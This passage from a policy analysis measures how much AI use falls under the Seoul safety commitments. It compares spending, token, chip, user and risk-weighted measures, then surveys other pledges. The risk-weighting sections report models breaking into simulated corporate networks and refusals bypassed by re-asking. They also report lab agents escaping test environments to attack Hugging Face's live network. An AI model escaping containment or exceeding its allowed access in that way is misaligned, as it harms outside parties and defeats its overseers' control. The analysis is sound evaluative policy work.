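Weighting by spending gives the signatories a much larger share. In an analysis that Minevich reports, Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Its average price per token was therefore about four times the platform's average and about seven times the average for everyone else.

Anthropic alone brings coverage by spending to about 50%. If all other developers charged the same price per token as one another, the other signatories would raise coverage to between 64% and 72%, under the same guesses about MiniMax and Z.ai. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI's and Google's leading models cost more than most Chinese ones. Coverage by tokens on the same platform was 36% to 50%.

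The argument for measuring spending is that a token used to write difficult software should count for more than one used for a routine summary, and that customers pay more for work they value more. OpenRouter is a good place to test this because its customers can switch models easily. Many still pay Anthropic's prices when far cheaper models are available, so they presumably get more value from Anthropic's models.

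But a high price can also reflect scarcity or market power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. The company says demand exceeded its available computing power. That margin could partly reflect better models and partly a shortage of good alternatives. The accounts don't separate the two, so spending isn't a clean measure of the value of the work.

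Spending shares also change when a company changes its prices. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% (Thubron, 2026, *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices*). The next day, OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter rose from 362 billion to 838 billion, and its share of tokens doubled to 11%. If all of those tokens had gone through Luna, OpenAI's revenue from them would still have fallen by more than half. Coverage measured by spending would have fallen even though a signatory's model was processing more tokens.

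Price cuts by non-signatories have the opposite effect, making the Seoul commitments appear to cover more of the market. Xiaomi cut some of its API prices by as much as 99% in May. After a 99% cut, the same work would carry a hundredth of its previous weight.

A spending measure leaves out free use, including most ChatGPT users, Google's AI answers in search and open-weight models on a company's own servers. Tom's Hardware estimates that even Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, spent up to $640 million on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. Spending is a reasonable weight for questions about the AI market, such as how much revenue depends on companies that have signed. As a way to measure coverage of AI use, it avoids the faults of token counts but has others.

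### Activity or computation?

The main argument for counting tokens is that they include the work of agents, which a user count misses. Pichai calls tokens "another great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption and says many of them represent a problem being solved.

The Decoder disagrees, arguing that Google's totals mainly measure computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use its products or benefit from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash supports this argument. If a model uses 17 times as many tokens to answer the same questions, its total rises 17-fold even though people are using it no more than before.

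The objection is stronger against totals than against shares. If every model became 17 times wordier, the share of tokens covered wouldn't change, because covered tokens and total tokens would grow by the same factor. The share is distorted when they grow at different rates. Suppose signatories handle 30 of every 100 tokens, and only their models become 17 times wordier. Signatories would then handle 510 of every 580 tokens, so coverage would rise from 30% to 88% even though no other company had signed and the models were doing no extra work.

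Real companies already differ in this way. AI video has driven much of ByteDance's growth, while Google's total includes short answers to search queries. Comparing the two companies' totals partly measures how many tokens a video takes.

Customers can inflate the figures as well. ITPro reports that Uber encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, and spent its annual AI budget in four months. Uber then had to cap spending. Yang describes shopping bots that haggle with each other and use large numbers of tokens without producing a sale, and warns that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. This could happen to token coverage if governments praised signatories for raising it, because a company could help raise it by making its models think for longer.

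Tokens are still the best available measure of how much work people give to models, but the published totals can't support a precise coverage figure. Companies could improve them considerably by reporting fresh input, cached input and output separately for each model, with video and audio listed on their own. Much of this should be easy, since they already charge different prices for the first three.

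## Risk-weighted usage

A token count gives the same weight to a recipe and to an agent searching a hospital's network for weaknesses. Risk-weighted usage multiplies each use by the harm it could be expected to cause, which is the probability of harm times its severity. The coverage ratio becomes:

C = sum(v_u × p_u × h_u × s_u) / sum(v_u × p_u × h_u)

Here v_u is the volume of use u, p_u is the probability that one unit of it causes harm, and h_u is the size of that harm. As before, s_u is 1 if the model's developer signed and 0 if not. The product p_u × h_u is the risk weight.

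Suppose people ask for a million recipes, and each has a one in 10 million chance of causing $1,000 of harm through food poisoning. The expected harm is $100. Suppose also that 1,000 agents with administrator access work on company networks, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage. Their expected harm is $100,000. The agents account for 0.1% of the uses and 99.9% of the risk, so the coverage ratio depends almost entirely on whether their developers have signed the commitments.

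### How the riskiest 1% can decide the answer

If the riskiest 1% of use is weighted 100 times as heavily as the rest, it makes up about half the total (100 of 199 points). The effect on coverage depends on how much of that 1% signatories handle. The table below applies the middle token estimate of 34%, based on the reported Chinese total, to the other 99% of use. The signatories' shares of the riskiest 1% are invented.

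| Weight of the riskiest 1% | Coverage if signatories handle 90% of it | Coverage if signatories handle 20% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the rest) | 35% | 34% |
| 10 | 39% | 33% |
| 100 | 62% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 21% |

The 90% column would apply if most dangerous use involved the newest closed models, and the 20% column would apply if attackers mostly preferred open-weight models from companies that haven't signed. At a weight of 1,000, coverage is already close to the signatories' share of the riskiest use, and the other 99% of use has little effect on it.

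### What could set the weights

A use could reasonably be given more weight depending on the model's dangerous capabilities, its tools and permissions, who is using it, and whether the developer has published its parameters.

The evidence is best for capabilities, because governments now test them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. Models had also begun to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they could complete only apprentice-level ones.

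A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. A weight based on this test would have jumped from zero to its maximum between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next.

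The test was easier for the models because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

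A test like this measures whether a model succeeds when someone directs it at a target. The probability in the formula also depends on how often people do that, which no capability test can measure.

Even the relative weights of two models depend on which result one uses. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, which would give it about 60% of their weight. But it completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven, which suggests a weight nearer 15%. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, its weight would be zero, because it never achieved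 the most severe outcome, running its own code on the target, while the leading models averaged 20 successes.

The case for including tools and permissions is that a model can do much more damage if it can run code, log in to accounts and keep working for hours. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models alone "materially understates the risk", and that assessments should cover the model together with its software, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen, a consultancy, stands to gain from more spending on cyber defence, but the point seems right. AISI also says that better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results on its network.

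Usage data includes very little information about permissions. It can show how many tokens come from agents, as on OpenRouter, but no public count seems to separate agents that can only read a public website from agents that can change a company's passwords.

Evidence about users comes mainly from official threat assessments and company reports. The NCSC judges it highly likely that AI tools will enable more state and non-state groups to break into computer systems. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, a practice the Future of Life Institute lists among the company's strengths. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which, according to Booz Allen Hamilton, AI did almost all the work.

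Weights based on these reports would be biased, because OpenAI can look for misuse in its own service but nobody can monitor every private copy of a DeepSeek model. A signatory that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds would therefore seem to have riskier users than a company that never looks. Records from victims may not identify the model used. The Jakarta Post mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but it doesn't name the models. An attack can't be classified as covered or uncovered if the model's developer is unknown.

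Publishing a model's parameters matters mostly because the developer loses control over access to the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require that control. The developer also can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

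Open-weight models can also prevent harm. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive says that such systems could stop millions of other attacks. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. A weight that counts only harm leaves out these disputed benefits, so it doesn't measure whether a use does more harm than good.

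### Risk before or after safeguards

The four factors don't determine whether the weight should measure risk before the developer's safeguards (inherent risk) or after them (residual risk). If 80 units of use are covered and 20 are uncovered, all with the same inherent risk, then coverage weighted by inherent risk is 80%.

Now suppose the commitments lead signatories to introduce safeguards that cut the risk of covered use to a quarter of its previous level. The covered units then carry 20 points of residual risk in total, the same as the uncovered units, so coverage weighted by residual risk is 20 / 40, or 50%. The safeguards have therefore lowered measured coverage by 30 percentage points, even though total risk has fallen from 100 points to 40 and no signatory has left the commitments.

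If the signatories had perfect safeguards, coverage would fall to zero, and if they then removed them all, it would return to 80%. A government that used this figure as a target would reward companies for making their products more dangerous.

A coverage measure therefore needs to weight usage by inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards. The companies promised to manage the risks of their models, so the natural denominator is the total risk to be managed. Similarly, to measure what share of a city's fire hazard is in buildings with sprinklers, an analyst would rate each building as if it had no sprinklers. If buildings were rated by the damage they suffer with sprinklers running, more effective sprinklers would lower the measured share.

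Residual weights are still useful for deciding what to do next. In the example, the uncovered 20% of use now accounts for half of the remaining risk. If the developers behind that use signed and introduced equally good safeguards, total risk would fall from 40 to 25. Existing signatories would have to cut their own remaining risk by another 75% to achieve the same reduction. Recruiting therefore looks easier, which would not be apparent from the inherent figure of 80%.

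The choice also affects how to read the government tests. For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards, which didn't stop it from attempting attacks. On these results, the American models have more inherent risk, but Kimi K3 could easily be more useful to a member of the public with bad intentions.

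Inherent risk is hard to measure in practice because nobody observes the use that would occur without safeguards. Attackers can choose their model, and they have good reason to choose one that won't refuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. (They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.) If attackers move from Claude to GLM-5.3 for this reason, Claude's misuse record will improve and its inherent risk will look low. It is better to base inherent weights on tests with the safeguards off, and on what the model has permission to do, than on records of misuse.

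### Use inside laboratories

Between July and September 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached external systems during tests or training. Booz Allen Hamilton describes the July attack on Hugging Face as a case in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network.

All four companies have signed the Seoul commitments. But no customer asked for any of this work, so neither a count of customers nor a total of tokens sold would include it. A measure that leaves it out would give zero weight to some of the most dangerous AI activity of the year.

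There are still decent reasons to leave out the work that companies' agents do internally. "Usage" normally means use by customers, and companies don't publish how much of this internal work there is. The little that is known comes mostly from companies that disclose incidents, so including it could make the signatories' share of risk look larger than it is.

The reasons to include internal use are stronger. Laboratories run their newest models before anyone else does, sometimes with safeguards off so that testers can see what the models can do. The Seoul promise to assess risks also applies before a model's release. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a broad internal release instead of afterwards, using evidence that ended a month before the Hugging Face attack.

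Including internal work can change coverage a good deal. Suppose customers account for 1,000 units of use, each with a weight of 1, and signatories handle 600 of them. Coverage is 60%. Adding 10 units of internal work, all by signatories and each with a weight of 50, increases both the covered amount and the total by 500, which brings coverage to 1,100 / 1,500, or 73%.

That increase is correct but easy to misread as good news. The incidents are a reason to give internal work a higher weight, which raises signatories' coverage because they do so much of it. Nominal coverage shows only that the companies whose agents got out had made a promise about severe risks, and the incidents are evidence about how well they kept it. It is sensible to include internal work but report it on a separate line, so that readers can see how much of the total comes from customers.

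### When open-weight models catch up

The laboratory incidents suggest that much of the danger lies with signatories, but misuse of open-weight models could move it elsewhere within months. AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and estimated that the two trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

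The estimate combines results from 70 short tasks and a long simulated attack on a company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it, but V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is therefore probably more than seven months. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against applying the results to anything other than cyber.

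Other estimates of the lag are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one for the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI puts V4-Pro about 8 months behind, but it measures overall capability rather than cyber capability specifically. Help Net Security reports that in December 2026 Haigh cited a lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

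Price matters as well as ability, because an attacker who fails can try again. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. A cheap model that succeeds less often per attempt could therefore still deserve a high weight.

Some of this risk is covered. DeepSeek hasn't signed, but Z.ai has, so under the developer rule an attack with GLM-5.3 is a covered use. Z.ai made the same promise as OpenAI, but once GLM-5.3's parameters are public, Z.ai can't monitor the copies or ban the people who misuse them. Risk-weighted coverage could stay high while a growing share of the covered risk comes from models that no signatory controls, so open-weight use is worth reporting separately too.

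### How banks and climate treaties set their weights

Banking regulators have used risk weights for decades. In 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that a bank's capital should be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at 50%, and a bond from the government of a rich country counted at zero. A bank with 100 million in mortgages therefore needed 4 million in capital, half what it needed for 100 million in company loans.

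The weights were a compromise that supervisors could apply, though nobody thought that every company loan was equally risky. Banks soon learned to exploit this, since a loan to a shaky company earned more interest than one to a solid company and needed no more capital. Politics also affected the weights. European rules let banks give Greek government bonds a weight of zero, and in 2012 private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

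The Committee's next set of rules, in 2004, let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models. In 2013, it reported that when 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans, the differences between their models were enough to move a bank with a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. Regulators later limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its risk-weighted total, and they added a second requirement that does not use risk weights.

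A bank wants low risk weights because they reduce the capital it needs. An AI developer's preference would depend on its audience. A signatory would want high weights for its own products if it wanted the commitments to look comprehensive, but low ones when talking to a regulator. Signatories shouldn't set the weights, because they would have a reason to skew them in either case.

The weights used for greenhouse gases have a better scientific basis. Governments convert each gas to carbon dioxide equivalents by multiplying its mass by its global warming potential, which is how much heat a tonne of it traps over a chosen period compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane's global warming potential is about 28 over 100 years but about 80 over 20 years, because methane traps a lot of heat and then breaks down fairly quickly.

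The choice of period is a value judgement that greatly affects the result. If a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane, methane makes up 22% of the weighted total over 100 years and 44% over 20. Dairy farmers and coal companies therefore have reason to disagree about which period to use. A similar choice would arise for AI, since counting only this year's harm would give more weight to fraud, while counting harm over the next few decades might give more weight to engineered diseases.

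People gamed these weights as well. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a tonne of HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories could earn that many credits by destroying one tonne, and some appear to have produced more of the gas to destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. With AI, a signatory could raise coverage by giving its agents more dangerous permissions, since each agent would then carry more weight.

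Risk weights for AI usage would depend on the user's intentions and could be out of date after the next model release. Greenhouse gases are easier to weight because a tonne of methane behaves the same way whoever emits it, and scientists can measure what it does.

### Are the weights just guesses?

A fair objection to risk weighting is that AI risk weights would be guesswork. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic from past cases, because there haven't been any. Informed people could easily disagree about a weight by a factor of 100. In the 90% column of the earlier table, raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 raises coverage from 39% to 85%, so an index's designer could choose weights to support almost any conclusion.

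But equal weights are also a guess. Counting every token equally implies that a token used for a recipe has the same expected harm as one used to attack a power grid, which is implausible. The count seems neutral only because its weights all equal 1 and so don't appear in the formula.

Critics reasonably reply that equal weights are wrong in the same way every year, so a change in the ratio reflects a change in who uses what. Equal weights are also hard to manipulate. These are reasons to publish the unweighted figure next to the weighted one, much as banks must meet both risk-weighted and unweighted capital rules, but not to use the unweighted figure alone when the question is about danger.

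Officials already make the kind of judgements that risk weights need. In its threat assessments, including those on AI, the NCSC ties terms such as "realistic possibility" to stated ranges of likelihood. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework that grades AI risks by application, scale and level of intelligence, and separate Chinese guidelines with four levels of incident severity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These systems help rank uses by risk, but none of them shows whether one use is 10 or 1,000 times as risky as another.

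Ranking uses by risk is enough to set limits on coverage, even without exact weights. Suppose signatories handle 35% of all use, and the riskiest 1% of use has a weight above 1 while the rest has a weight of 1. If signatories handle 90% of the riskiest use, coverage is above 35% and below 90%. If they handle 20% of it, coverage is above 20% and below 35%. These ranges don't overlap, so finding out who handles the riskiest use would narrow the estimate more than further debate about the exact weights. Developers could help by reporting how many of their agents can run code or change other systems, with internal agents listed separately.

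## The Seoul commitments under every denominator, side by side

Nominal coverage of the Seoul commitments runs from about a third to 100%, depending on the denominator. The table gives the main figure for each denominator and the range that other reasonable choices or better data could produce.

| Denominator | Coverage | Date | Range | Data quality | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
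| Nine leading developers, counted equally | 78% | June 2026 | 54–78% | Good | Who is on the list |
| Developer of the single best model | 100% | September 2026 | 0% or 100% | Good | Noise when the top scores are close |
| Developers within 10 points of the best model | 71% | May 2026 | 63–100% | Fair | Width of the band |
| Operations in known training runs above 10^25 FLOP | 96% | Mid-2025 | 80–96% | Poor and old | Undisclosed runs |
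| Chips by user | 38% | December 2025 | 31–51% | Fair | Installation delays, and how Google and Meta divide their chips |
| Chips by owner | 66% | December 2025 | 66–69% | Fair | Chips that customers rent |
| People who use a covered assistant | 71% | Late 2025 | 46–90% | Poor | Overlap between assistants, and missing Chinese totals |
| Inference tokens | 34% or 54% | Mid-2026 | 20–65% | Poor | China's total |
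| Risk-weighted usage | No defensible number | None | None | Almost no data | Who handles the riskiest use |

Tokens have two figures because the reported Chinese total of 500 trillion a day gives 34%, while a lower total of 210 trillion gives 54%. The rows for chips, users and tokens count all the AI that signatories make or run, including much that the scope clause excludes.

### Why the figures differ

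Coverage can vary widely with the unit counted, even when the list of developers stays the same. Among the known training runs above 10^25 FLOP, signatories account for 75% of the developers, 91% of the models and 96% of the training compute.

The 38% for chips by user is the most misleading figure in the table because of which developers are included in the total. Many of the other 62% of chips probably do work that has little to do with frontier models, so that share should not be read as belonging entirely to rivals outside the commitments. If the total included only the five large signatories' chips and those of Chinese companies, the signatories would have 86%. The total for users is much narrower because it includes only people who open an assistant. Part of the gap between 38% by chips and 71% by users therefore comes from who is included in each total, and would remain whatever unit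 was used.

Missing data accounts for most of the uncertainty about tokens and users. The worst case for users, 46% coverage, requires 940 million people to be using uncovered assistants. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports just over 600 million generative AI users in China. If few people elsewhere use uncovered assistants, the worst case rises to about 57%, and the middle estimate of 550 million uncovered users looks about right.

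### Rising and falling since May 2024

By headcount, coverage of the 26 companies counted earlier rose from 62% in May 2024 to 77% in February 2025. Because the list of companies is fixed, the figure could have fallen only if a signatory had withdrawn.

Coverage by chip ownership has also risen. Four of the five largest owners are signatories, and together they had 66% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In early 2024 all five, including Oracle, which is not a signatory, had 63%, so the four signatories' share has grown by at least 3 points.

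Over the same period, coverage of a fixed level of capability fell. In May 2024, a signatory had the best model in the world, so coverage at that level was 100%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the summit, scores 130 on Epoch AI's index. By 29 May 2026, all nine developers on that index had scored at least 146.5, which put them past the 2024 frontier. Three of the nine hadn't signed, so coverage at that level had dropped to 67%.

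Governments persuaded four more companies to sign, which raised the share of companies covered by 15 points. In the meantime, several companies that hadn't signed caught up with the models that had prompted the commitments, so coverage measured by capability fell 33 points.

Token figures don't go back to 2024, but coverage also appears to have fallen on OpenRouter, where American models' share of traffic dropped from roughly 70% to 30% in the year to August 2026. Even with a generous allowance for Z.ai and MiniMax, coverage there fell by at least about 20 points.

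For the world as a whole, even the direction of the change is unclear. Google processed about 15 trillion tokens a day in May 2025, about 21% of the combined total for Google and China, using China's 2025 average. Google's share then rose to 43% if China's official figure for March 2026 is right, or fell to 18% if the reported figure for June is right.

### One signature more or less

Campaigners for wider adoption need to know how much coverage each new signature would add and how much a current signatory's departure could remove. The next table gives the largest possible change in each direction, in percentage points. The token row uses the reported Chinese total.

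| Denominator | Most valuable new signature | Gain | Most damaging departure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine leading developers | DeepSeek or Alibaba | 11 | Any of the seven signatories | 11 |
| Single best model | None | 0 | OpenAI or Google, depending on the index | 100 |
| 10-point capability band | Moonshot or Alibaba | 14 | Any of the five signatories | 14 |
| Known large training runs | ByteDance, Huawei or Aramco | Under 4 | xAI | At least 37 |
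| Chips by user | Probably a large Chinese developer | Under 6 | OpenAI | 11 |
| Chips by owner | Oracle | 5 | Google | 25 |
| People who use a covered assistant | ByteDance | Up to 10 | OpenAI | 29 |
| Inference tokens | ByteDance | 25 | Google | 15 |
| Risk-weighted usage | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

ByteDance is the obvious company to approach if the aim is to cover more use. Its signature would raise token coverage from 34% to 59%. With the lower Chinese total, coverage would rise from 54% to 96%, which is hard to believe because it would leave only 19 trillion tokens a day for all uncovered use of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and every other Chinese developer. ByteDance also comes first by users. The Standard's *ByteDance, Zhipu AI, and Alibaba named to TIME's top 10* reports that Doubao had more than 155 million weekly users in 2026, and that daily use topped 100 million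 during February's Lunar New Year holiday.

But ByteDance isn't in the 10-point capability band. A campaign focused on the most capable models would approach Moonshot or Alibaba first. One focused on who owns the chips would approach Oracle, even if the Seoul text would require little of it. A campaign that only counted companies would sensibly approach whichever one was easiest to persuade, regardless of its size.

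The table may understate how much coverage Alibaba's signature would add. The Standard also reports that people have downloaded its Qwen models more than a billion times and built over 200,000 other models from them. Under the developer rule, Alibaba's signature would cover every use of the original models, including uses on private servers that don't appear in any token count.

By training compute, chips and users, the worst departure would reduce coverage far more than the best new signature could increase it, because most of the largest companies have already signed. This is not true for tokens. A campaign that measures its success by users should therefore put much of its effort into keeping OpenAI, while one that uses tokens should put more into recruiting ByteDance.

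Risk weighting produces no result here, although it could easily change the order. DeepSeek's or Moonshot's signature might be the most valuable if attackers mostly use open-weight models, but if the greatest danger comes from agents inside leading laboratories, losing OpenAI or Anthropic as a signatory might do the most damage.

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the Seoul commitments contacted several Chinese companies before the summit. Only Zhipu signed at the summit, but Singer doesn't think the others necessarily lacked interest, and many of them signed similar commitments in China seven months later.

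### Other commitments

In the figures so far, a developer counts as covered only if it signed in Seoul. Several non-signatories have made promises elsewhere, and counting those would raise the numerator without changing the denominator.

**The Chinese commitments.** In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them. Zhipu must also have signed, because Singer counts 16 of the 17 as new to such promises and Zhipu was then the only Chinese company on the Seoul list.

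The signatories promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Singer finds the language very close to Seoul's in places. The Chinese text has more on data security, critical infrastructure and open-source models, though, while the Seoul commitments focus on red lines and what a company will do when it reaches one. The Chinese promises may also carry more official weight than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the industry alliance behind them drew up an earlier pledge whose recommendations later informed China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

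**The EU code of practice.** The European Union published its code for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In September 2026, 21 signatories were listed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

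According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the code's safety chapter is optional for companies that don't build the most advanced models, so a small company that signed may have promised nothing about severe risks. A company that didn't sign, such as Meta, must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

The list has also become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gives the number as 26 at the start of August 2025, and it later fell to 21. All the companies Euronews names, from Google to the German start-up Aleph Alpha, were still on the list a year later. The departures lowered the headcount but probably made almost no difference to coverage by chips or tokens.

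On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

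Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single way to test models. Some of it was also still only planned in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

The newest promises are in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. Developers promised to publish their models' capabilities and known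 risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Stanciuc notes that the developers set no shared limits on risk.

Five days earlier, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba, Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese video business) and others had launched a pledge on AI agents. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the pledge includes risk assessment, monitoring while agents run, and an automatic cut-off when they behave abnormally. It covers a type of product rather than frontier models, so a company could follow it without assessing whether its best model is too dangerous to release.

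### Counting any promise

The table below compares different commitments using the same three denominators. The token column again uses the reported Chinese total and leaves out non-signatories' models that run outside China.

| Commitments | Nine leading developers | 10-point capability band | Inference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 78% | 71% | 34% |
| Chinese commitments of 2024 | 33% | At least 29% | At least 25% |
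| EU code | 56% | 43% | 23–31% |
| White House accord | 56% | 57% | 23–31% |
| Paris Call | 33% | 29% | 9–16% |
| Any of these | 100% | At least 86% | At least 59% |

The Chinese row counts only Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and its token figure includes only ByteDance, so the true figures could be higher. The EU and White House ranges are the same because the known totals for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of both. The split of the remaining tokens among ChatGPT, Microsoft, Meta and the other signatories is uncertain.

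Counting companies that made any voluntary commitment, not just Seoul's, raises token coverage from 34% to at least 59%. Almost all the gain comes from the Chinese commitments. The White House accord adds nothing because all six of its companies had already signed in Seoul. The EU code and the Paris Call add mostly small developers, plus a few larger companies such as Hugging Face and ServiceNow that aren't known for frontier models. Headcount coverage reaches 100%, since DeepSeek and Alibaba were the only two of the nine companies that hadn't signed in Seoul.

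This combined figure is easy to misuse because quite different promises count equally toward it. ByteDance is included because it agreed to test for severe threats, and OpenAI because it agreed, among other things, not to release a model whose risks it can't bring below a threshold. The 59% is the share of tokens from developers that have promised something about safety, and it shouldn't be read as the share from developers that have promised to stop when risks are too high.

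It makes more sense to choose one promise and count every developer that has made it. For example, six of the nine leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral) have agreed to outside checks on their safety work, under either the White House accord or the Paris Call. They make up 67% of the developers but only 23% to 31% of tokens. Even then, the promises match only loosely, because an auditor who checks that a company follows its own controls does a different job from an expert who tests the model.

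### Claims of "most" and "leading"

Singer wrote in January 2025 that "most of the companies involved in producing powerful generative AI models" had signed either the Seoul or the Chinese commitments. The denominator here is the number of developers of powerful models, and signing either set of commitments counts. The claim holds up well. Even on the list of 13 developers, which includes all the large Chinese absentees, at least ten had signed one or the other. But the claim does not imply that most AI use is covered, or that most of these companies have agreed to Seoul's red lines.

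The claims at the Seoul launch were bolder. In the UK government's press release, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised transparency from "the world's leading AI companies". Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, went further and said that "the major AI companies around the globe" agreed on basic safety standards, where "the" suggests all or nearly all of them.

If "leading" refers to the developers of the best models, Sunak was right, because coverage was 100%. "Major" and "around the globe" are harder to defend, because they imply a count of large developers worldwide. Only 62% of the 26 companies had signed at that point, and one of the signatories was Chinese.

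Wang and colleagues use "leading" loosely in a different way, for the 15 companies that made earlier commitments to the White House in 2023. That group included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir but no Chinese developer, so the implied denominator is closer to prominent Western technology companies than to the developers of the most capable or most widely used models.

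## Which denominator answers which question

People quote coverage figures for different reasons. A regulator may want to know whether a new danger will first appear at a company that has promised to look for it, while a campaigner may want to know how much AI use is not covered by any commitment. Most people are asking one of four questions.

| Question | Best denominator | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
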